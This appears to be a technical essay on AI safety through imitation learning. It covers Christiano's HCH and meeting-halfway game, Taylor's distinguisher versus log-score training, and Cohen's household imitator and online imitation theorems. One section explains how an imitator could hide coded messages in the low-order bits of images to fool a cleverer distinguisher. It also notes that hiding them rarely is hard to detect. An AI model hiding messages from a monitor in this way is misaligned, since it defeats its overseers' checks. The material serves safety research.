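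Ordinary training, which minimises KL(human‖robot), does not avoid the problem if the robot has even a slight chance of completing a fast stack. Suppose each attempt succeeds once in a thousand times and otherwise ends in a collapse. The robot that minimises this divergence always attempts the fast stack, so it fails 99.9% of the time, with a divergence of 6.4 nats. If it attempts the fast stack in only 5% of trials and stacks slowly in the rest, the divergence rises to 9.4 nats, because the slow stacks use up probability that could have gone to something the human does.

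We want the robot to produce a slow, successful stack, which the human never does. Christiano concludes that mimicry doesn't guarantee that a machine will do only what its user would do, and that we should not even want this guarantee. The machine's behaviour will depend on how it approximates a goal it cannot reach. His fallback is to have the machine maximise a quantity instead, such as a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour.

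### Changing the measure or the demonstrator

The example depends on treating a slow stack and a collapse as equally different from a fast stack. If the record showed only success or failure, a robot that stacked slowly 95% of the time and failed 5% of the time would have exactly the human's probabilities, so the total variation and both KL divergences would be zero. It would match the human in a given trial with probability 0.905, slightly less than the 0.95 for a robot that always stacked slowly.

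A finer solution is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If a fast and a slow stack are 1 unit apart, and either is 10 units from a collapse, the robot that always fails is 9.5 units from the human, the one that always stacks slowly is 1.45 away, and the one with the human's success rate is 0.95 away. But someone has to choose the distances between outcomes, which is easy enough for blocks but much harder for written answers to questions, where a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a page.

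The choice of measure also matters outside robotics. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) contrasts an imitator whose outputs are numerically close to a person's, one that behaves exactly like the person with 5 fewer IQ points, and one that a human judge cannot tell from a human. Each is near-perfect by some measure, but he would trust only the second to keep the person's good qualities.

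Michael Cohen, whose theorems on online imitation come later, does not think the blocks example refutes mimicry. In an online discussion, he argued that a good approximation of ideal sequence prediction is enough. Such a predictor minimises the divergence from the human's policy to its own by updating on the data as a Bayesian would. With too little data or a poor approximation, it could fail as the robot does, but it will learn whatever human behaviour it is able to learn. Cohen said that asking it to also solve tasks in its own ways is just wishing for a safe and more capable AI.

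His reply works if the realizability condition holds, meaning that the human's policy is among the candidates. The block-stacking robot example is set up to violate this condition, so the dispute is partly about how often it will fail for real imitators. Yudkowsky expects exact imitation to be harder than superior performance. He argues that it is easier to build a machine that beats the historical Go master Shūsaku than one whose play a scholar can't distinguish from Shūsaku's. Christiano later explained that he was mostly thinking of machines that imitate a person who has other AIs to help. If the helpers improve in each round of training, the imitator will eventually be unable to keep up.

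In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano gives his own remedy, which changes what the human does. It is a game with three players. Hugh is a human, Arthur is the AI that will learn the task, and Eva is another AI that acts as a judge.

1. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at the results and guesses which came from whom.
3. Eva learns to guess better. Arthur learns to look like Hugh, and Hugh tries to look like Arthur, but Hugh must always complete the task.

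In the block example, Eva soon learns that Hugh stacks quickly and Arthur stacks slowly, so Hugh slows down to fool her. Arthur can no longer pass for Hugh by failing, because Hugh never fails, but he can by stacking slowly. When both always stack in 10 seconds, every distance in the table is zero.

The game can also get stuck. Christiano says it can teach Arthur whatever lies in the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities, meaning the tasks that both can do in ways Eva cannot tell apart. These may be far fewer than the tasks that both can do. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but the intersection of their abilities includes no way to move. Cohen therefore objected that the scheme seemed to get the worst of both worlds.

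Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the game with a 2004 algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, in which one program finds a rule that separates the expert's behaviour from all the imitator's attempts so far, and another looks for a policy that the rule would classify as the expert's. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the machine cannot learn to. The rule becomes "whoever collects the star is human", and the machine may lose many points by chasing stars, even if it could have scored as highly as the human without them. Abbeel and Ng's expert keeps playing as before, whereas the human in Christiano's version looks at the rule and stops collecting stars so that the judge can learn a different rule.

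In Christiano's proposal, Arthur would normally act alone, so Hugh would not have to keep demonstrating every action. Occasionally, the system would pause before carrying out Arthur's choice, and Hugh would choose an action without seeing Arthur's. Eva would then guess which action was whose. Arthur would gain a point if she guessed wrong and lose one if she guessed right.

The resulting imitator matches a policy that Hugh adopted so that a particular machine could follow it, and no longer acts with the probabilities Hugh would if left to himself. He would adopt a different policy for a machine with different weaknesses.

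### Fooling a judge or predicting the real answer

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, by Jessica Taylor, compares two ways to score an imitator. The training data are questions and a human's answers to them. In the first method, a program called the distinguisher guesses, as Eva does, whether an answer came from the human or the imitator, and the imitator scores higher when the guess is wrong. Machine learning researchers call this generative adversarial training. In the second, which Taylor calls retrodiction, the imitator gives a probability distribution over answers. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's actual answer, which is the log loss with the sign reversed.

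Her Sudoku example favours the distinguisher. Suppose that the human always solves Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't. A distinguisher doesn't need to be good at Sudoku to check a finished grid, so it can catch the imitator and show the designers that the imitation has failed. The designers couldn't tell this from the log score alone. If the imitator gives the human's real answer a probability of one in a billion, that is a bad result for a Sudoku with only one solution, but it might be excellent for a paragraph of free text, which the human could have written in many other ways.

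The log score does better on hidden messages. Suppose the human always supplies photographs of cat drawings, and the imitator supplies similar photographs with messages hidden in them. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) explains how this can fool a distinguisher that is cleverer than the imitator. The lowest-order bits of an image already look random, so the imitator can replace them with a message in a code that only the recipient can read, and the distinguisher will see nothing unusual.

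Retrodiction gives the imitator no reason to hide messages in its pictures, because it is scored only on pictures that the human made. Any probability it puts on pictures with messages leaves less for the human's pictures. If the imitator hides messages in half its pictures, and the human's pictures would almost never contain them by accident, its score falls by about 0.7 nats per picture. But if it hides them in one picture out of a thousand, its score falls by only 0.001 nats per picture, which is easy to miss among the ordinary errors of training.

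The two methods also require different abilities. A program that can imitate the human efficiently can get a good score from the distinguisher by doing so. For the log score, it must also calculate how probable a given answer was, which can be much harder. Suppose a person picks two large prime numbers and announces only their product. A program can easily do the same, but to calculate the probability of the announced number, it would have to find the primes. Language models avoid this difficulty by assigning an explicit probability to each successive piece of text.

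Neither method by itself tests whether the imitator's answers agree with one another. In the favourite-colour example, a distinguisher needs both answers from a conversation to tell the person from the memoryless imitator. If it labels matching pairs human and mismatched pairs artificial, it is right three times out of four. Likewise, the log score reveals the missing memory only if it includes the probability of the second answer given the first. So anyone training an imitator of one particular person, the problem Taylor and colleagues pose, has to decide whether to score individual answers or whole conversations.

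### A fresh copy for each question

Christiano's best-known definition is HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH" and involves no scoring or training. In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, he imagines a human with a machine that answers questions by perfectly imitating how that same human would answer. The imitated human has such a machine too, and so on without end. Christiano thought HCH was easy to specify very precisely, and considered it the best precise model of what a person would conclude with plenty of help and thought.

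Write π(a | q, M) for the probability that the person answers a when they receive question q and can consult a machine M. HCH is then a machine that satisfies

M(a | q) = π(a | q, M) for every question q and answer a

M appears on both sides, so the equation may have many solutions. If the person passes a question straight to the machine and repeats its answer, any answer to that question satisfies the equation. A commenter on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) described a more sinister solution, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer.

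One can avoid this by building the machine up in levels. Let M₀ be the person with no machine, and let each next level be the person with the level below:

Mₖ₊₁(a | q) = π(a | q, Mₖ)

Every level now has exactly one meaning. With M₂, for example, the person can question copies who can consult further copies, who must answer alone. Christiano's proposal for building something like this is called amplification. A machine learns to imitate the person, the person uses that machine as an assistant, and a new machine learns to imitate the person working with the assistant. He expects imitators to end up in the block-stacking robot's position here, because the demonstrator improves with every round.

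### What a copy remembers

A copy in HCH has all the memories the person had at the starting moment, along with the question and the answers it gets from the copies it consults. It does not know what any other copy is doing. Each question goes to a fresh copy, so no copy remembers being asked an earlier one.

Using a fresh copy for each question separates identity from memory more clearly than any of the earlier definitions. Every copy of someone who has preferred red since childhood will say "red", because the copies share that childhood. But if the person decides by tossing a coin, each copy tosses its own, so their answers can differ. In that case HCH gives the same table of answers as the memoryless imitator, although each answer comes from a perfect imitation of the right person.

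The asker can help by including earlier answers in the question: "You said red a moment ago. What is your favourite colour?" But the person is then reading about a conversation they can't recall, which doesn't normally happen to them. They may doubt the note or decide to change their answer, so the copy's consistency depends on how much the person trusts notes.

The same thing can happen inside a single question. Suppose a copy planning a dinner asks one copy to choose the main course and another to choose the wine. If the second question doesn't mention the first, the wine may not suit the food, even though the same person chose both. Asking several copies the same question will average out slips of attention, but it won't correct a false belief the person held at the start, because every copy holds it.

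The copies' short lives make this harder. In the version Christiano described to Yudkowsky, people would live for a single day and pass messages to one another, and nobody would have a picture of the whole. The limit was a day because one can't collect enough training examples of people working for a month. Yudkowsky imagined copies who know arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, but then have to stop. He could not see how they would ever invent an advanced technique from calculus, unless they followed instructions for a computation that none of them understood. They would then be like the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who produces sensible replies by following rules for manipulating Chinese characters, without knowing the language.

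Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far one can break intellectual work into pieces, and he hoped to settle this by experiment. He thought that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers.

In his variant called Strong HCH, a copy continues to exist after its first answer and remembers the exchange, so the asker can send it another message. Messages can also contain pointers to other copies. This lets one copy put another in touch with a third that has already worked on part of the problem, without having to summarise everything the third has learned. In the colour example, a follow-up question to the same copy gets the same answer with probability 1, but a question to a new copy still gets a new coin toss.

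Ought, a research organisation that worked on breaking up intellectual tasks, tried a related arrangement with real people. In its relay experiments, programmers worked on the same problem one after another for ten minutes each, and everyone after the first had only the code and notes left by earlier programmers. As in HCH, each member had no memory of the others' work, but the members were different people instead of copies of one person. Someone reading their own notes can often guess what they meant, while a stranger needs more explanation, so a relay of different people could do worse than a relay of copies. However, different people can also combine knowledge that no single member has, which copies of one person can't do. If a relay of different people is asked for its favourite colour, a note that reads "we answered red" might keep the answers consistent, but members without a note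 will each name their own favourite.

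## Cohen's household imitator and Wei Dai's questions

The definition of HCH assumes a perfect imitation of the person and leaves open how to get one. Michael Cohen started with the data instead. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 online post, he proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and recording what they typed. Their keystrokes are the actions, everything they receive between keystrokes is an observation, and a machine learns the whole group's policy.

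In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether these imitations would copy particular people or some kind of average, and whether they would know that they were imitations. Cohen replied that the people would take turns at the computer and could work together, and that the machine would output actions with "approximately the same probabilities" as they would. If a strange enough observation would make the household suspect that it was inside a computer, the imitation would suspect this too.

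Dai thought this could mean several things. The probabilities might be conditional on all past inputs and outputs, on the inputs alone, or on only part of the record. The machine might pick one person at random and imitate them from then on, or it might pick again for every action, in which case it might give a different name each time someone asked "What's your name?" Dai asked for a formal definition of the probabilities and the training procedure. Cohen gave one, Dai found faults in it, and Cohen began to fix them.

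### Candidate households

Cohen originally planned to find the most probable policy and freeze it once there was enough data. His formal version keeps the people available to take over when the imitator is uncertain. He named it HSIFAUH, for "Humans Stepping In For An Uncertain HSIFAUH".

The candidate policies are Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, used almost the same machines as candidate models of the world. A candidate household has four kinds of tape:

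- The observation tape holds what the household receives. The candidate reads it once, from beginning to end.
- The noise tape holds an endless series of fair coin tosses, which the candidate also reads once.
- The working tapes serve as memory.
- The output tape receives the actions.

The coin tosses give each candidate a probability for every action, so each candidate defines a policy. Whatever a candidate writes on its working tapes stays there from one step to the next, so its actions can depend on the whole history. This was Cohen's answer to the question of what the probabilities are conditional on. In the favourite-colour example, one candidate reads a single coin toss, writes "red" or "blue" on a working tape, and copies out that word whenever the question is asked again.

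At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It estimates how much it would learn about the household's policy if the household chose the next action.
2. If the estimate is above a threshold ε, the household chooses, and the imitator updates its posterior over the candidates.
3. Otherwise, the imitator draws an action from the Bayesian mixture and leaves the posterior as it was.

The imitator's own choices do not count towards the posterior because only the household's choices are samples of the household's policy.

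### When the imitator asks

The estimate in step 1 is the expected information gain, which is the expected KL divergence from the new posterior to the old one:

G(h) = Σ ξ(a | h) KL(w(· | h, a) ‖ w(· | h)), summed over the possible actions a

By Bayes' rule, this is the same as

G(h) = Σ w(π | h) KL(π(· | h) ‖ ξ(· | h)), summed over the candidates π

The gain is therefore the average divergence of the candidates from their own mixture, which is large when they disagree. If every candidate chooses the next action by tossing a fair coin, the gain is zero, even though the action is unpredictable. The imitator asks the household because it is uncertain which candidate is correct, never merely because the household acts randomly.

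None of the terms in the second sum can be negative. If the household's true policy πᵈ is among the candidates, its term is therefore at most G(h), which proves a bound that Cohen stated in the discussion. Whenever the imitator acts for itself,

KL(πᵈ ‖ ξ) ≤ G(h) / w(πᵈ | h) ≤ ε / w(πᵈ | h)

With a threshold of 0.02 bits and a weight of 1/2 on the true policy, the divergence is at most 0.04 bits. But if the weight is 1/1000, the bound is 20 bits, which guarantees very little. Suppose candidates with a combined weight of 0.999 would answer "yes" to some question, while the true policy, with a weight of 0.001, would answer "no". The expected gain is only 0.011 bits, which is below the threshold, so the imitator does not ask. It says "yes" 999 times in 1,000, and its divergence from the household is almost 10 bits. The imitator can't detect this, because it can't identify the true policy among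 the candidates. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter note the same limitation of a similar bound.

Their paper also explains why the questions become rare. If the prior has finite entropy, the imitator has only a finite amount to learn. Each question has an expected gain of more than ε, so under the imitator's prior, the expected number of questions is less than the entropy divided by ε. With a million equally probable candidates, the entropy is about 20 bits, so a threshold of 0.1 bits limits the expected number to about 200. A household with low prior probability could require many more questions, though the expected number is still finite.

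Cohen thought this rule gave his scheme an advantage over HCH. If the real human always acts as a manager and hands out the smaller tasks, such as making a spreadsheet, the imitator never sees how the human would do them. Cohen's imitator calls on the household for any task it is unsure about.

Dai suggested choosing at random when the humans should answer, but was unsure which rule was better. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains the idea of random selection. It would eventually put the yes-or-no question above to the household and expose the mistake, but it would leave the imitator to face most new situations alone. Cohen conceded that nobody can calculate the information gain exactly in practice, but said that an approximation would make the imitator less efficient rather than unsafe. That is true if the approximation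 is too high, but if it is too low, the imitator acts when it should have asked.

### Many households and one name

To learn from many households, Cohen would put all their interactions into one long history and begin each observation with a tag for the household that received it. The replies need no tags, because each follows the observation it answers. To get a particular household's answer, a user puts that household's tag before the question. The candidates can learn from all the data how people generally behave and use the tag to predict how one household differs.

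The tag has the same role as the latent variable that stood for Anna or Ben in the driving example, except that the user sets the tag and the imitator observes it. The imitator keeps imitating the same household as long as the user keeps the same tag.

But a tag picks out a household of several people. Cohen answered the question about names by saying that the name would change as often as the person at the computer did. Suppose four people take turns of 100 actions each. If someone asks for a name at two consecutive steps, chosen without regard to the turns, the household gives the same name both times in 99% of cases. An imitator that picked one of the four at random for every action would repeat the name 25% of the time, and one that always imitated the same person would repeat it every time. To match the household, an imitator has to keep track of who is at the computer, which the tag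 does not show.

### Two answers about the weather

Dai then noticed a problem with leaving the posterior unchanged when the imitator acts. Some candidates may model the household as having good weather that day, and others bad weather. If the imitator uses a different candidate for each answer, it can contradict itself.

Suppose the good-weather candidates have a combined weight of 0.6 and the bad-weather candidates 0.4, and someone asks twice about today's weather. If the imitator draws a candidate afresh for each answer, the probability that the answers contradict each other is

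2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

Cohen admitted that he had missed this. His fix was to draw all the actions between one household action and the next jointly from the mixture. The table compares this with the original plan of freezing the most probable candidate, assuming that candidate is a good-weather one.

| First answer, second answer | Fresh draw for each answer | Joint draw | Most probable candidate |
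|---|---|---|---|
| good, good | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1 |
| good, bad | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| bad, good | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| bad, bad | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0 |

Each answer taken alone is "good" with probability 0.6, whether the draws are fresh or joint. Only the joint distribution of the answers differs, as in the favourite-colour example. The frozen candidate is also consistent, but it achieves this by ignoring the 40% chance of bad weather.

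The rule for asking the household makes such contradictions less common. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected information gain is 0.97 bits, so an imitator with a lower threshold would ask about the weather instead of answering. If the threshold is 0.1 bits, the imitator answers only when the less probable kind of weather has a weight below about 0.013. At that weight, two fresh draws contradict each other 2.6% of the time. But if fifty unrelated facts divide the candidates in the same way and someone asks about each twice, the chance of at least one contradiction is 73%, so Cohen's repair is still needed.

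### Three procedures with the same result

Cohen pointed out that drawing the actions jointly is equivalent to drawing one candidate from the posterior and following it until the household next acts. It is also equivalent to having the imitator update on its own outputs as though the household had produced them.

To prove this, suppose that the imitator chooses the actions a₁ to aₙ between two household actions, and let hₖ be the history just before aₖ. Leave out the probabilities of the observations, which are the same for every candidate. Under the joint draw, the probability of the actions is

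P(a₁ … aₙ) = Σ w(π | h₁) π(a₁ | h₁) … π(aₙ | hₙ), summed over the candidates π

Now suppose the imitator draws one candidate and keeps it. It picks π with probability w(π | h₁), and π then produces the actions with probability π(a₁ | h₁) … π(aₙ | hₙ). Summing over the candidates gives the same formula.

For the procedure that updates, divide P(a₁ … aₖ) by P(a₁ … aₖ₋₁) to get the probability of aₖ given the earlier actions. The result is

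Σ vₖ(π) π(aₖ | hₖ), where vₖ(π) ∝ w(π | h₁) π(a₁ | h₁) … π(aₖ₋₁ | hₖ₋₁)

The weights vₖ are what Bayes' rule gives if the imitator treats its earlier outputs as the household's. Drawing each action from the updated mixture therefore gives every sequence of actions the same probability as the joint draw does.

In the weather example, answering "good" changes the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 1 and 0. The result also holds for less definite candidates. Suppose the good-weather candidates say "good" 90% of the time and the bad-weather candidates say it 10% of the time, independently for each answer.

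- If the imitator updates, its first answer is "good" with probability 0.58. The weight of the good-weather candidates then rises to 0.54/0.58, or 0.93, and the probability of a second "good" is 0.845.
- If the imitator keeps one candidate, both answers are "good" with probability 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49. Dividing by 0.58 gives 0.845 again.

This is an instance of Kuhn's theorem, where the drawn candidate is the complete plan. The equivalence requires perfect recall, as *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states. An imitator that can't see its earlier answers can't update on them, but it can still be consistent about the weather by storing the candidate it drew.

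The imitator keeps the updated weights only until the household next acts. It then goes back to the posterior based on the household's choices alone, so its guesses never become permanent evidence about the household. But even a temporary update can mislead an imitator, as it did in the game with the levers.

### Answers on either side of a human action

Cohen's repair works only until the household next acts, because the imitator then draws a new candidate. Suppose the imitator says that the weather is good, the household then chooses a restaurant, and someone asks about the weather again. If the choice of restaurant gives no evidence about the weather, the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4, and the second answer is "bad" with probability 0.4. Cohen acknowledged this problem and expected it to become rarer as the household acted less often. He felt that it should be avoidable but had no solution.

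The imitator can't keep its temporary weights. After it says "good", the bad-weather candidates have zero weight. If the household then mentions that it is raining, no candidate fits the record.

Reusing the random number that selected the candidate would help. Suppose the imitator picks a number between 0 and 1 and uses a good-weather candidate if the number is below 0.6. If the choice of restaurant leaves the weights unchanged, the same number selects the same kind of candidate again. If the weights move to 0.7 and 0.3, the imitator changes its answer only when the number lies between 0.6 and 0.7, which happens one time in ten. This works when the household's action doesn't depend on what the imitator said. If the household has read the answer "good" and reacted to it, the old random number is no longer independent of the new weights, and reusing it can distort the probabilities.

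If the household reports rain after the imitator has said the weather is good, a contradiction is unavoidable. The imitator guessed wrong about a fact the household could see from the window, and keeping the imitator's own answers consistent can't correct that error.

### A household that reads its own past

The imitator can act much faster than people. Dai pointed out that the real household would therefore never see most of what the imitator saw, and that the candidates that best predicted the household would be those that had not seen it either. Cohen then withdrew one of the tasks he had listed as possible for the imitator, learning a new skill from a textbook. The household could still look through past actions and observations before choosing, and he thought the last hundred or so would be enough for many tasks.

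However, if the household acts once in a thousand steps and reads the last hundred, it sees only a tenth of what has happened since its last turn. An imitator that named its favourite colour five hundred steps ago may now name another, because the household would not have seen the earlier answer. A candidate can store everything on its working tapes, but the candidates that gain weight are those that behave like the household, so their actions will not depend on what the household never read.

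Dai asked how someone could take over a computer program that the imitator was partway through writing. Cohen answered that the person could search the record for the message that started the project, and that the code could have plenty of comments and documentation. A single action could also be a large piece of the program. Dai concluded that a perfect imitator would behave like a person who has amnesia between steps but can review earlier actions and write notes. Cohen agreed. Dai thought such a person would be a worse programmer than someone with a normal memory.

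This changes what the probabilities mean. In behavioural cloning, πᵈ(a | h) is the probability that a person chooses a after living through the history h, but here it is usually the probability that they choose a after reading about h. These probabilities can differ even if the person reads every word. Someone who has typed the first half of a story may already have decided how it ends, but someone who only reads that half has to invent an ending.

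The version that stops learning before anyone uses it avoids some of this, because the household acts at every step of training and can remember its earlier actions. Cohen suggested switching to this version once the entropy of the posterior was low enough. The imitator's target would then be a household with normal memory, but its history might soon be longer than that of any household in the data.

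### The steps the household remembers

After the household steps in, its members remember doing so, which may change how they behave the next time they act. Dai objected that the most probable candidates would not account for this.

Cohen replied that a candidate could assign probabilities to what the household remembers. If the household acts once in a thousand steps, it has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of remembering the last action. Dai then imagined a candidate that assumes the household always remembers the last action. If the household acts twice in a row, this candidate predicts the second action very well, and its low probability rises sharply. Dai wondered whether an imitator that predicted this large update would ask the household at every step.

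The imitator probably would not ask, because it decides by the gain it expects. Suppose that candidates of this kind have a combined weight of 1/1000, and that the household's next action would show whether they are right. As in the earlier yes-or-no example, the expected gain is only 0.011 bits, although the imitator would gain almost 10 bits if the household did remember. The imitator therefore does not ask unless the threshold is very low. The candidate's success also wouldn't last, since it will predict badly the next time the household returns after a long absence.

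A better solution is to tell the candidates when the household acted. Dai suggested an input showing whether the household had chosen the last action, and Cohen extended this to every earlier action. A candidate can then distinguish the steps that the household remembers from those the household has only read about. Cohen and colleagues later used this in their theorems, where each step of the history also records who chose the action.

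If q is the record of who chose each action, the policy to imitate is now

πᵈ(a | h, q)

But q depends partly on the imitator. The household might live through half of the history with a low threshold, and a thousandth of it with a high one. Two imitators with different thresholds could therefore have different targets for the same recorded conversation, because the household would remember different parts of it.

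### Invented childhoods

Dai also asked about memories from before the record began. Cohen said that a good enough imitation would have childhood memories, though false ones, since it never had a childhood. Dai then asked whether the imitation would make up memories of a particular age if the data contained no conversations about it, and whether it would remember them later. He also asked whether it might panic, as a human might, if those memories eventually stopped seeming plausible.

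Cohen didn't know what computation would produce the memories. He expected candidates without them to lose weight to the extent that predicting the household's actions required the memories. That is a reason to expect the imitator to learn such memories from data, but it doesn't determine which memories the imitator should have when the data contain none.

Suppose someone asks where the person at the computer spent their summers as a child, and the candidates give equal weight to 100 towns. The expected information gain is 6.6 bits, so with any reasonable threshold the imitator asks the household and gets a true answer. It would have to invent an answer only if the household were no longer available or the threshold were very high.

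To match the household's joint distribution, the imitator has to stick to an answer it has invented, since a real person hardly ever names two different towns. If the imitator made a fresh draw for each answer, it would name two different towns 99% of the time. If it keeps one candidate, it keeps both the town and the details that go with it, such as whether there was a beach. But in Cohen's online version, it keeps the candidate only until the household next acts.

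The invented town also stays in the record, so the household may later read that one member spent every summer in a place that person has never visited. They might correct the record or play along. The imitator is supposed to do whatever they would do, so whether an invented memory lasts depends on how real people react to false statements about their own lives. Cohen answered the worry about panic by asking whether the real humans panic when they step in to choose an action. They might well be alarmed to find a made-up childhood under their own name.

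## Fully general online imitation learning: a definition with theorems

Three years after the household discussion, Cohen and colleagues published a new imitator, with proofs of how closely it follows the human demonstrator. As in the household scheme, the human chooses the action when the imitator is uncertain, but the imitator no longer draws its own actions from the Bayesian mixture.

The theorems cover tasks that never restart. One of the paper's examples is a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients will want. The imitator therefore starts with no data and learns during a single endless run, which is what "online" means in the paper's title.

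### The imitator

Each step of the history now has three parts. The flag qₜ is 1 if the demonstrator chose the action and 0 if the imitator did, and the action aₜ and the observation oₜ follow it:

hₜ = q₁a₁o₁ … qₜ₋₁aₜ₋₁oₜ₋₁

The imitator has a finite or countably infinite list of candidate policies, each with a positive prior weight. At every step it does the following:

1. It computes the posterior weights, counting only the actions that the demonstrator chose (those with q = 1).
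2. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps a top set. A candidate is in this set if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the candidates ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives to that action. It takes the action itself with this probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability that is left over, it queries the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

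In symbols, with θ for the probability of a query:

πⁱ(0, a | h) = min π(a | h), over the candidates π in the top set

θ(h) = 1 − Σ πⁱ(0, a | h), summed over the actions a

πⁱ(1, a | h) = θ(h) πᵈ(a | h)

The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1. A smaller α means a larger top set and more queries. The top set never has more than 1/α members, because the candidate in nth place can't have more than 1/n of the combined weight of the first n.

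Suppose the top set contains two candidates from the first section, one that always says red and one that tosses a coin for every answer.

| Action | Always red | Tosses a coin | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| blue | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The imitator says "red" itself half the time and asks the person the other half. It never says "blue" itself, because one candidate in the top set gives that answer probability zero. If the person does toss a coin, the answer is "red" with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, counting both the imitator's answers and the person's. So the imitator does not match the person exactly while it is still learning. But as long as the true policy is in the top set, any action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the person were acting, which here is 1.5 times.

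### Two names and one colour

Wei Dai worried that an imitator might give a different name each time someone asked its name. Suppose one candidate would answer "Anna" and another "Ben". Under the new rule, the minimum is zero for both names, because neither candidate would ever give the other's answer. The minima add up to zero, so the imitator queries the person with probability 1 instead of mixing the two answers. The person gives their name, and the wrong candidate's weight drops to zero.

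The rule also handles the yes-or-no question that the household imitator got wrong, where the true policy had a weight of only 0.001. If α is below 0.001, the new imitator is certain to ask, because the rule depends only on whether serious candidates disagree, not on expected information gain.

The imitator queries when candidates disagree, but randomness within one candidate doesn't make it query. Suppose the only candidate left in the top set is the policy from the first section that picks red or blue at random and then repeats its earlier answer. The minimum is this policy's probability, so the imitator never queries. It picks a colour at random, say red. The history now contains "red", so the imitator says "red" again the next time someone asks.

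The imitator's answer is added to the history that the policy takes as input, but is not used as evidence about which policy is right. The posterior can therefore stay the same while the answers remain consistent. Unlike Cohen's repair of the household imitator, this still works after the person has acted, because the record remains.

### How often the imitator asks

Theorem 1 limits the queries. Write |A| for the number of possible actions and w for w(πᵈ), the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. The expected sum of the cubed query probabilities, over the whole infinite run, satisfies

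E[Σ θ(hₜ)³] ≤ s, where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The infinite sum of cubed query probabilities can be finite only if the query probability shrinks towards zero, but the imitator may still ask infinitely often. If it queried with probability 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. In general, the theorem allows up to s^(1/3) t^(2/3) expected queries in the first t steps.

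The proof begins with an easier problem, in which a predictor sees every item of a sequence.

1. Average the predictions of the n highest-ranked candidates, weighted by their posteriors. Over the whole infinite sequence, the expected sum of this average's squared errors is at most 6/w + 3.
2. One can recover the nth candidate's predictions from the average of the top n and the average of the top n − 1. If the candidate has at least a share α of the weight, its squared errors are at most 2/α² times those of the two averages added together.
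3. The top set has at most 1/α members, so the squared errors of all its members add up to at most 1/α × 2/α² × 2(6/w + 3), which is α⁻³(24/w + 12).
4. Candidates that are all close to the truth are also close to one another, so their minima add up to nearly 1. Going from errors on single actions to the total missing probability costs a factor of |A|.

However, the imitator sees what the demonstrator would do only when it queries. The squared missing probability at a step is θ², and the imitator learns from that step with probability θ. The theorem has a cube because the product of these two is θ³.

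The bound is very loose. In the example with the two colour candidates, let each have prior weight 1/2, let α be 0.01, and let the person toss a coin for every answer. Then s is 120 million. The imitator queries with probability 1/2 until the person either says "blue", which rules out the always-red candidate, or answers "red" to seven queries in a row, which removes the coin-tosser from the top set. The expected number of queries is just under 2, and the expected sum of cubes is about 0.5. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

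### How closely it matches

The other theorems depend on the true policy staying in the top set. Call this event C. Theorem 2 gives its probability:

P(πᵈ is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w

The true policy loses posterior weight only when the demonstrator takes actions that other candidates predicted better, and this is unlikely to keep happening by chance. The proof tracks the inverse of that weight, which does not rise on average when the demonstrator acts and does not change when the imitator acts. A positive quantity like this reaches K times its starting value with probability at most 1/K. To drop out of the top set, the true policy's weight has to fall from w to below α, so K is w/α and the probability of dropping out is at most α/w.

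In the colour example, the theorem guarantees that the coin-tosser stays in the top set with probability at least 98%. The actual probability is 99.2%, because the coin-tosser leaves the set only if the person's first seven replies are all "red", which has probability 1/128. In that case the imitator says "red" forever and never asks the person again.

Theorem 3 shows that the imitator's own choices converge to the demonstrator's. If α is smaller than w,

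E[Σₜ (Σₐ |πⁱ(0, a | hₜ) − πᵈ(a | hₜ)|)³ | C] ≤ s / (1 − α/w)

This follows from Theorem 1. When the true policy is in the top set, each minimum is at most the true policy's probability for that action, so the imitator's probabilities fall short of the true policy's by a total of exactly θ, the query probability.

Matching single actions better and better is still not enough, because an early mistake can change everything that comes later. Theorem 4 therefore compares whole transcripts of t steps. It requires a condition called fairness, under which nobody reacts to who chose an action. Given C, and measured in nats,

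KL(imitator‖demonstrator) ≤ s^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w)

"Imitator" here means the whole arrangement, including the steps at which the demonstrator acts. Each action is at most 1 + θ times as probable under the imitator as under the demonstrator alone, so each step adds at most ln(1 + θ) to the divergence, which is less than θ. Summing over the steps gives the bound's main term, which grows as t^(2/3). If the transcript becomes eight times as long, this term quadruples, so the bound per step halves, although the total bound keeps growing.

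Theorem 5 is about dangerous events. Let B be any event in the first t steps, with probability p if the demonstrator had acted throughout. Under fairness, the probability that B and C both happen when the imitator runs is at most

t²s / (ln X − 3 ln ln(1 + X^(1/3)))³, where X = t²s / 27p

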